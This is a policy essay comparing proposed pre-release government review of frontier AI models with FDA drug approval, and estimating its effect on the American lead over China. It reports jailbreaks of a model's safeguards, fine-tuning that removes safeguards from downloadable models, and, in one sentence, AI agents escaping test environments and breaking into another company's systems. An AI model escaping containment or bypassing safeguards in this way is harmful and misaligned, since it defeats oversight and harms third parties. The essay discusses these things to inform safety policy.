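The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. It names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. Such a power could go unused for most releases, which would then face no added wait, whereas an approval rule would apply to every covered model, including harmless ones.

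Liu would keep the June order voluntary but add independent assessors from research centers that already work for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another step for each model would take time, but thinks the delay is manageable because these centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, so they wouldn't need time to set up.

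Another option is a self-regulatory body that the industry pays for and the government supervises, like the one for American stockbrokers. Industry funding could pay for more reviewers, as user fees did at the FDA. How long models waited would depend on the timetable the body adopted.

The cases so far give a rough idea of how long an approval rule would delay a model. If Congress required 30 days of testing, release would be delayed by zero to 30 days, depending on how much of the testing overlapped with the company's own. If the testers found a serious weakness, fixing it might take another two or three weeks, judging by Fable 5. The total delay would then be about seven weeks at most, if reviewers started promptly and agreed that the fix had worked.

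Reviewers may not start promptly, because CAISI is small and, according to the Atlantic Council, underfunded. A mandatory rule would also bring in companies that don't volunteer today. If several of them submitted models in the same month, some models would have to wait for review, which wouldn't make them any safer.

### State laws

The main state laws on frontier AI do not require approval before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but can do so on launch day. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed a law that adds yearly independent audits from 2028, but these will examine the developer's practices without delaying any particular model.

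## Where AI models resemble drugs and where they differ

The harm from delaying a release depends on how much the product would have helped people in the meantime. The benefit depends on the dangers that testing uncovers during the delay, and on whether anyone could have undone the damage later. AI models differ from drugs in both respects, and some of the differences make waiting more harmful while others make it less so.

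Three papers compared AI models with drugs before the American government had held back a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is the most favorable to requiring approval. It draws on interviews with 20 experts, compares large AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, and recommends that developers prove to a regulator that their models are safe before selling them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage at which to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) were more doubtful and thought that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier models, partly because nobody can list the possible harms in advance.

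### How long a model stays in use

The beta blocker propranolol reached American patients about two and a half years after British ones, and doctors still prescribe it almost 60 years later. AI models are replaced much sooner, and few last 60 weeks. In November 2026, *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley 2026) reported that models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers, and that most of the traffic went to models less than two months old.

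New models also arrive much faster than they used to. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted the flagship models of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Period | Flagship releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
| First half of 2026 | 23 | about 8 days |

A Chinese count, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic alone released 14 flagship models between the start of the year and September 22, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average gap between flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second. If a rule required 30 days of testing for each one, Anthropic's next model would often be ready before testing ended. If the rule covered all seven developers in the table, about four models would be under test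 at any time.

If a model's life is 10 to 15 months, as the critics say, a delay of a few weeks looks fairly small. The Vercel data suggest a larger loss. Suppose a model's traffic is highest at launch and halves every six weeks, and its replacement arrives on schedule. The model then loses about 19 percent of its lifetime use if it is delayed 13 days, the length of the hold on GPT-5.6, and about 39 percent if it is delayed 30 days. By comparison, a typical FDA review lasts 9.6 months, or about 8 percent of a ten-year sales period for a drug.

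The developer bears these losses, and they are this large only if its rivals don't have to wait too. If every model is released 30 days late, each one stays current for as long as before, because its replacement is also late. Users are then always 30 days behind, but they still have the previous model while they wait. If that model is two months old, the new one is usually only modestly better. People with AIDS in the mid-1980s, by contrast, had no earlier drug to take while they waited.

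Because AI models have a short product life, delay hurts a company that has to wait alone more than it would with a drug, but it hurts most users less. The exception is a model that can do something no earlier model could, such as finding software flaws that defenders urgently need to repair. As with drugs, most of the harm from delay probably comes from a few important products.

Frequent releases also make it harder to say what counts as a new product. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within about three weeks of launch. The FDA already handles this problem in medical software, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. A developer can include a plan for later changes in its application, and then needs a new approval only for a new use. The FDA also has a quicker route for devices that resemble an approved one, but over several generations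 some devices have become very different from the product the agency originally examined, and AI models could change as much within a year.

### What a test can show

Drug regulators often disagree about how to measure a result, but they usually know which result they want, such as fewer deaths or a healed ulcer. The AI Now Institute points out that general-purpose AI has no agreed result to test for, and that its makers seldom make claims specific enough to test.

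AI models have no agreed test of safety either. The government treated one way around Fable 5's safeguards as a reason to withdraw the model, while Anthropic considered the finding trivial. Londoño complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic says that preventing all such workarounds, known as jailbreaks, is probably impossible, so a rule that allowed none would stop every release.

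After the dispute Anthropic began drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

The technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would score low on the first criterion, because much weaker models produced the same results. A standard like this might have settled the argument in days.

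Even a good score on a test of hacking skill would not measure harm. It would only be an early indicator, like the T-cell counts that the FDA accepted for AIDS drugs. A drug company can later check whether such an indicator predicted correctly by running a trial that counts deaths, but nobody can run a controlled trial of a model's effect on the security of a whole country's computers.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not thought of many of the risks of frontier AI, and that people tend to infer future dangers from past ones. They propose writing detailed disaster scenarios and then estimating the damage. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (August 2026) suggested a way to do this, modeled on the American terrorism insurance program. Under that program, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year, and insurers must estimate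 what it would cost. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The program costs the government $4 to $7 million a year.

An exercise like that could not show whether a particular model is safe, but it could give officials a better idea of how much a month of testing is worth. Carpenter and his co-authors concede that an AI disaster might be far larger than the attacks insurers now consider. They expect pricing to calm exaggerated fears and reveal neglected risks.

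Without an agreed standard, a long delay may still resolve very little. AEI argues that mandatory vetting would do little for security, which is most likely to be true if the testers cannot say what result would make them refuse a model. In this respect, a week of waiting is less worthwhile in AI than in medicine. But AI tests take much less time. A drug trial must wait for patients' bodies to respond, while testers can run many copies of a model at once and read the answers the same day.

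Review of AI models is also cheaper because the June order covers only danger. The main new requirement of the 1962 drug amendments was proof that a drug works, and by Grabowski's estimate the amendments roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. The AI Now Institute wants AI developers to show benefits too, because otherwise nobody can judge whether they outweigh the harms. That is a fair point, but requiring such proof for approval would bring in much of what made drug regulation expensive. It would also be hard to decide which of a model's thousands of uses to test.

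### One product with many uses

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a model's many uses make delay more harmful, because a single decision holds up all of them. For example, someone who wants help reading a medical scan has to wait while testers assess hacking risks.

The AI Now Institute, by contrast, thinks FDA-style review works best for a finished application, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, because people can say what the tool should do and check whether it does. It thinks listing the underlying model's possible harms in advance may be impossible. For the model, it suggests that financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread from one bank to another, may be a better guide.

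The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to require a regulator's approval for the underlying model, and a second approval for some high-risk applications. It argues that a regulator should step in once it can identify a risk but before the risk has spread. A flaw in the model passes to every product that other companies build on it, so a regulator that waits for those products may act too late.

Which institute is right depends on the danger. Bias in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the model, so it makes sense to test the hiring tool. A model that can break into computers needs hardly any further development to do so, so it makes sense to test the model itself before anyone builds an application with it.

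The critics are right that the more uses a model has, the more people lose when a developer holds back the whole model. But a developer can instead hold back one use, which a drug company can't do with a pill. When Fable 5's safeguards block a security request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Fable 5 still handles everything else. An AI company can also limit a model to certain customers, much as the FDA can now restrict some risky drugs to settings such as hospitals.

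Anthropic deliberately sets the filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This mostly affects programmers. For everyone else, a model without its hacking skills is better than no model, so officials could make delay much less harmful by asking developers to switch off only the worrying function while testing continues. With GPT-5.6, officials instead held back the whole model from all but about 20 organizations.

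### Taking a model back

AI models can be withdrawn far faster than drugs. At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it had disabled both by the end of the evening, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. With drugs, patients keep pills at home, and the pregnancy drug Makena stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The AI Now Institute says the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale.

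Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, asks how anyone could recall "bytes" when something goes wrong. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off. This weakens the case for delaying release, because officials can correct a mistaken release within hours. But they can't undo every harm, since someone who has used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the model is switched off. A sudden recall also hurts the businesses that rely on the model, so it is an expensive substitute for testing.

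Developers of downloadable models, by contrast, publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone can copy them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), nobody can recall these models once they are released, and users can get around the built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which people disabled safeguards by training the model further on harmful examples. Developers are trying to make models resistant to such tampering, but nobody can yet reliably measure how well this works.

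Before a developer releases a downloadable model, testers can at least modify it as an attacker would. OpenAI retrained its downloadable gpt-oss models to be harmful and reported that even these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes this kind of worst-case testing before release a priority. Delay is worth more for downloadable models than for almost any drug, because testing before publication is the only chance to stop a dangerous model.

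Yet according to the available accounts, the White House framework leaves out downloadable models. One defense is that in 2025 the best downloadable models were about a year behind the best hosted models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That lag gave officials time to see how people misused hosted models of similar ability, much as the FDA could learn from British patients. But *Beyond the Binary* reports that the gap is closing rapidly, which leaves less time to learn.

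### Who bears the risk

The harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, although thalidomide famously injured children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In most cases, patients can weigh the danger against their own illness, and people with AIDS demanded the right to do so.

When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, almost all the risk falls on people who never chose to use the model. The AI Now Institute describes the same problem in ordinary settings, where employers, banks and the police use AI on people who often don't know about it. A user's willingness to accept a risk is no argument for an earlier release if the harm falls on other people. AI Now adds that doctors and insurers can refuse a drug even after the FDA approves it, and that AI has few comparable safeguards.

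Testing is therefore worth more than it would be for a drug that endangers only its users. The delay it causes may also do more harm, because models can benefit people who don't use them. For example, patients benefit when a hospital uses a new model to repair its software. The June order is meant to limit this harm by giving trusted partners who protect critical infrastructure early access to the model, but a small hospital that isn't among them still has to wait.

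Slow drug approval let Americans learn from side effects that British patients suffered first. Waiting would not protect Americans in the same way from AI models, which can harm people who don't use them. If a company released a model abroad first, a foreign attacker could use it against American computers before Americans had access to it. Most frontier models also have no earlier foreign release to learn from, because their developers are American.

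### Whom people blame

FDA reviewers in the 1970s had good reason to fear harmful approvals more than delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* expects reviewers of AI to think the same way, but the people who lose from a delayed AI model are much harder to ignore. Doctors in Rochester had hardly heard of the foreign drugs their patients were missing. When the government held back GPT-5.6, millions of people could read about it that day, and OpenAI's executives could complain directly to the White House. Congress used to investigate the FDA's approvals, whereas President Trump put off his own executive order because he wanted to protect the American lead in AI.

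The Fable 5 case shows some of the fear of blame seen in drug regulation. Officials shut down a popular model over one reported jailbreak, as we would expect if they thought they would be blamed for an attack. But they reversed the decision within 18 days, while an FDA reviewer could let a file wait for two years with little public complaint. Although two cases from one month are not much evidence, they suggest that pressure to release will keep delays shorter than in drugs, at least for large companies with access to senior officials. Some losses will still be invisible. If scientists discover a medicine a month later because they were waiting for a better model, nobody can name the patients who would have benefited from having it sooner.

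The same pressure can lead to careless approvals. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work in 2022, and objects that the agency has to report to the companies on how it spends the fees. Javorsky gives the example of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021. None of the 11 advisers who voted had said that the study supported the drug's effectiveness, and the manufacturer later abandoned it.

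### Large firms and small ones

Critics say approval favors large firms, which can pay lawyers and survive a delay. Supporters of regulation largely agree, although the three cited here do not measure the effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that compliance costs could reduce the number of developers, and the AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles limit competition. Javorsky writes that the cost of drug approval shuts out many small companies, which then depend on large ones to buy or invest in them.

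The figures from the 1960s don't clearly show that the 1962 amendments drove out small drug companies. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of companies introducing a new drug in the United States fell from 51 to 23, but the number of new drugs fell even faster, from 233 to 76. The average among companies that introduced at least one therefore fell from 4.6 to 3.3. If the large companies had simply taken over the work of the small ones, that average should have risen. The large companies may still have gained a larger share of the total, but these averages can't show whether they did.

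Biotechnology is also evidence against the strongest form of the claim, because small new companies built that industry in the United States while the FDA was still slow. This history is consistent with Javorsky's point that they depend on large firms, since a company can invent a drug without having the money to take it through every trial.

Generic drugs are the best evidence for the critics. Until 1984, their makers had to run their own trials, which protected established companies because newcomers had to pay for evidence that already existed. An AI regulator could also protect established companies if it made each small developer design and run its own safety tests. It could avoid this by running a shared set of tests itself.

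The cost of testing is unlikely to decide who can compete to build the most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the cost of a multi-stage clinical trial at tens of millions of dollars. Testing Fable 5's safeguards took thousands of hours, and 3,000 hours at $500 an hour would cost $1.5 million. Javorsky wrote in 2024 that producing a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few startups can afford that even without a review, and most startups build on models from larger companies.

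Startups may lose more from staged releases. When only selected organizations can use a new model, as with GPT-5.6, they get a head start over competitors who must wait for the public version. A rule that kept the model from everyone until testing ended would treat small customers more equally, but it would also keep the model from people who defend computer systems.

University laboratories and others who give their models away would have the most trouble paying for approval, because they may have no sales. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. That works for a hosted product, whose developer can count its users and apply for full approval as the number grows, but not for a powerful downloadable model, which may have few users on the day of its release and millions a month later, when nobody can recall it.

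## What a few weeks of review would do to the American lead over China

Whether a month of testing would end the United States' lead over China depends on how long that lead is and how much a late release delays later models.

### The claim

Critics of pre-release review seldom explain how it would affect the race with China. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* doesn't mention China. It praises Trump's aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and warns that a delayed model "could slow or stop progress across the entire economy." It also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in 2025 that restricting AI's development would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations."

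In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and thought they could do so without giving up the American lead (Amodei, 2026). A response published in September 2026 takes the opposite view in its headline, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026).

But Amodei was hoping to gain an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making AI safe would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably need an agreement with China. A 30-day test of a finished model is much shorter and leaves the developer free to train the next model at full speed, so it may not be dangerous even if slowing down for years would be.

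### How long the lead is

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages. The title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) is one interpretation of that result. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimated in November that America led by six to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lead.

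Most estimates in months use the same basic method. Researchers score many models on a common scale, take the best Chinese one, and look up when an American model first reached that score. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by May. It treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

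*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model therefore has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated each model's ability from its results and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The model looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek reported. It scored 90 percent on a public science test, against 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on two tests with unpublished questions, it scored 46 and 44 percent, against GPT-5.5's 79 and 78 percent. Companies can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so CAISI's figure is more believable. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, longer than its reported scores suggest, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

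The choice of tests mattered just as much for Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research group Epoch AI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI accounts for each test's difficulty, so it is a better guide to overall ability, while the Artificial Analysis index may be closer to what customers notice.

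Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The newest figure, from a user's reply to the forum post *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), is six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level that an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first passed on April 23.

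| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, 2023–25 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's paper, reported by CFR | The same model | 3–6 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Reply to Abu Baker, ECI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 6 months |
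| Freedom Frequency | Wang's own judgment, November 2026 | 6–9 months |

Some of the variation comes only from timing. The gap shrinks on the day a Chinese company releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. The figures also measure past gaps, and it is harder to predict how long China will take to match today's best American model. In July scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027, nine to eleven months after its April launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released six and a half months after Mythos Preview, scored slightly above the 161 that scaling01 had estimated for that model. If both scores are right, a Chinese model caught up sooner than scaling01 expected.

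Other reports give the gap as a percentage difference in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3 percent. We can't work out from these figures how many months China needs to catch up unless we know how fast scores are rising. A small difference in score can take a long time to close when models are near the top of the scale.

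The lead also varies by skill. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described 41 tasks in attacking the software inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. By September, however, an American developer was reporting that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity, though its own example is a lag of five months, only one month shorter.

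Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag of downloadable models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An expert quoted by Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, called the American lead "narrow and fragile." But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and makes its models harder to copy. Six months is a reasonable figure for a calculation, with a range of four to nine.

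All these estimates depend mainly on release dates, so they miss models that a company has finished but not released. In July scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models because the rules were so uncertain, and thought that more thorough American safety testing might hide another month of the lead. Testing has therefore already shortened the measured lead somewhat.

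### When waits add up

Pass-through is the share of a delay in public release that becomes a delay in developing later models. Suppose a company finishes model A on January 1 and needs 90 days to build model B and another 90 to build model C. Each model must go through a 30-day review before release.

If the company can start on B as soon as it finishes A, the pass-through is zero, and the company completes B and C on schedule. The public gets each model 30 days late, no matter how many models the company builds.

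If the company can't start on B until the public has A, it finishes B 30 days late and C 60 days late. The public then waits another 30 days for each. The pass-through is 1, and the company falls another 30 days behind its original schedule with each new model.

Delaying a model's public release probably slows an AI company's internal progress very little. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it to selected partners. They may not have had the final version all that time, but the dates show that a company can use a model in its own work well before outsiders get it. mtslive's *America First* also argues that slower public releases need not slow internal progress much, though the author calls this speculation.

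Pass-through could still be above zero for several reasons. The first is that developers use their sales to help pay for computing power. If a new model would raise a company's sales by 20 percent, a 30-day delay costs it 20 percent of one month's sales, or about 1.7 percent of a year's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If the company cut its research computing by the same 1.7 percent, it would lose about three days of progress in a year, which is a pass-through of 0.1. The 20 percent is only an example, and a company with willing investors might not cut anything.

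Developers also learn from their users, as Anthropic did when researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They can learn some of this from a limited preview for outside organizations, but 20 customers will find fewer problems than millions would. This feedback probably matters more for safeguards and everyday usefulness than for training a more capable model.

Pass-through would increase most if a model had to be reviewed before its developer could use it internally. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help to build their successors. If researchers had to wait 30 days to use their best model, the next one would be delayed, but by less than 30 days, since they could keep working with the previous model.

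Outsiders can scrutinize a company's internal work without making it wait. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. These evaluators can look for problems while training continues, and would delay the company only if they found something serious.

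### The calculation

The loss of lead is:

*lead lost = days of review × pass-through × number of generations whose waits add up − any new delay in China*

Some of these inputs are much better known than others:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Days of review | 30 | Maximum in the June order; the hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days |
| Pass-through | 0, 0.25 or 1 | Guess |
| Generations a year | 1 or 4 | Guess |
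| New delay in China | 0 | Guess |
| Current lead | 6 months | Measured, but between 4 and 9 depending on the method |

The number of releases in a year doesn't show how many generations there are, because developers work on several models at once and some releases are improved versions of the same model. Only releases that have to wait for the previous one should count as new generations.

These are the losses from a year's worth of planned development, with the share of a six-month lead in brackets:

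| Pass-through | One generation a year | Four generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 days (0%) | 0 days (0%) |
| 0.25 | 7.5 days (4%) | 30 days (16%) |
| 1 | 30 days (16%) | 120 days (66%) |

In the worst case, four generations that should take 12 months would take 16. If China kept up its pace, the six-month lead would be gone in about two years, or after those four generations if the lead is really four months. But this would happen only if American developers stopped work on their next model every time they submitted one for review, and Anthropic's early use of Mythos Preview suggests they don't.

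With a pass-through of 0.25 and four generations a year, the same rule would take more than six years to use up the lead. With one generation a year, the loss is 7.5 days a year, or about 2 percent of a year's progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. That is also a guess, but it is close to the result for low pass-through. Abu Baker argues that even a one-month slowdown of American AI companies would not lose the lead. This is true for a single month under any of the estimates based on overall ability.

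The table covers the lead in development, meaning what American laboratories can build. The lead in public products would shrink by up to 30 more days, because each finished model would wait for its own review. Even with zero pass-through, a six-month public lead would fall to five months and stay there. Companies and their customers would notice the lost month, but it would matter less to the government, which would have the model during the review, and to the researchers building the next one.

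A hold on one company may not change the national lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, seven days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Without the government's 13-day hold, the gap would have been 20 days. But the ECI estimate of Kimi K3's lag doesn't depend on GPT-5.6, because Kimi K3 only matched American models from several months earlier.

### How much progress fits into 30 days

METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its tasks are mostly in software. At this rate, 30 days of progress multiplies task length by

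*2^(30/110) ≈ 1.21*

since 3.6 months is about 110 days. A developer that is 30 days ahead can therefore handle tasks about 21 percent longer. If we use the slower doubling time of four months that scaling01 gives, the difference is 19 percent.

With a full six-month lead, American models could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long as Chinese models could, assuming both countries improve at the same rate. If the United States lost 30 days of that lead, the ratio would fall to about 2.6. That is a real loss, but most of the advantage would remain.

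The same 30 days would be hard to see on the ECI. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024, or a little over one point in 30 days. Progress may have sped up since. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best downloadable models were on average four months and eight points behind, which implies about two points in 30 days. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K3's score alone is more than four points wide, so a country could lose a month of its lead and no one could confirm it by comparing just two models.

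Drug reviews became about 20 months longer in the 1960s. The same delay in releasing American AI models would be more than three times as long as their lead over China. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 47-fold in that time. Drug companies could survive such a wait because a good medicine sells for many years, and because their foreign rivals had to go through the same review to sell in America.

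The second reason may not hold for AI, because Moonshot can publish a downloadable model from Beijing. Unless Congress also restricted the use of unreviewed foreign models, a review rule would mainly bind American developers. Each country's share of the drug industry therefore can't show what would happen to an American AI industry whose main rival is exempt.

### Delay on the Chinese side

Chinese companies also have to meet government requirements before a public launch. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion. In practice, a company must complete the filing before it opens a chatbot to people in mainland China. The rules mostly concern content, including politically forbidden answers.

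China's filing rules add little to the American lead in the calculation. They don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public, so Chinese researchers can build on an unreleased model just as Americans can. Any delay that filing causes is already part of the measured gap, so only a new Chinese delay would offset a new American one.

China doesn't seem eager to add a review period. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering and said the country had no plans to slow its AI development, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In the same month, the head of China's Ministry of State Security warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so the government may still tighten its rules for its own reasons.

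Reviewing American models before release could slow Chinese companies too, because some of them learn from American models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers did this on a large scale through fake accounts and networks that hid who was asking. A company can't collect answers from a model before it has access to it, so holding an American model for 30 days may also delay the copying by 30 days.

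Nobody knows how large this effect is. If a quarter of Chinese progress depended on copying American models soon after release, a permanent 30-day hold would cause a one-time setback for China of about 7.5 days. That would cancel the smallest loss in the table but not the larger ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should ask how the gap would change if the United States slowed down, and they identify distillation as an important influence that is relatively easy to fix. Blocking fake accounts would reduce distillation without delaying any customer's access.

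### Larger threats to the lead

The United States also has far more computing power than China. Parrack puts the advantage at nine to one, Wang at about seven to one and Astral Codex Ten at ten to one. Testing a model before release doesn't reduce that computing power. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

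That advantage could shrink if China got more advanced chips. Theft is a more sudden danger. Parrack warns that a country that stole an American model's weights could make up much or all of the lead overnight. On the six-month estimate, one successful theft would reduce the lead by more than a year of 30-day reviews would in the worst case.

Companies also lose time through their own mistakes. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months by the autumn of 2026. Over the summer, its AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might prevent enough of these setbacks that the United States would lose no speed.

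This is a better argument for watching development closely than for testing finished models. The agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, so a review just before public release would have come too late. But a review could save time if it found a flaw that would otherwise force a company to withdraw its model after launch, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5.

### What users lose while they wait

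*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists many benefits that people could go without while a new model is under review, including help with spotting rare diseases, matching patients to clinical trials and detecting fraud. It argues that any assessment of safety should count these lost benefits. That is right, but most users would still have the previous model, so they would lose only the new model's improvements over it.

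For many tasks the difference is small, and someone who wants a letter translated would not notice it. METR found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. At the same rate of progress, a model from 30 days earlier would manage about 22 hours. A company that wants an agent to take over a 25-hour programming job might notice that difference.

A short delay can be expensive for a whole country even when each user hardly notices it. Suppose Americans get $500 billion a year in value from AI, and a new generation of models raises this by 10 percent. A 30-day wait then costs them about $4 billion. If the review also lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by two percentage points, it prevents about as much expected loss as it causes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them, but they illustrate how a modest reduction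 in a very large risk could make up for a delay.

The loss is greatest when the new model can do something no earlier model could, and early access for selected users would help most in those cases.

Some customers might also turn to Chinese models while they wait. The House Homeland Security Committee's investigation, which included Airbnb and DoorDash, found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. A 30-day hold on an expensive American model would not change its price or how easy it is to adapt. A hold on a downloadable American model could matter more, since the committee says the United States has no competitive alternative to Chinese models at the price customers want.
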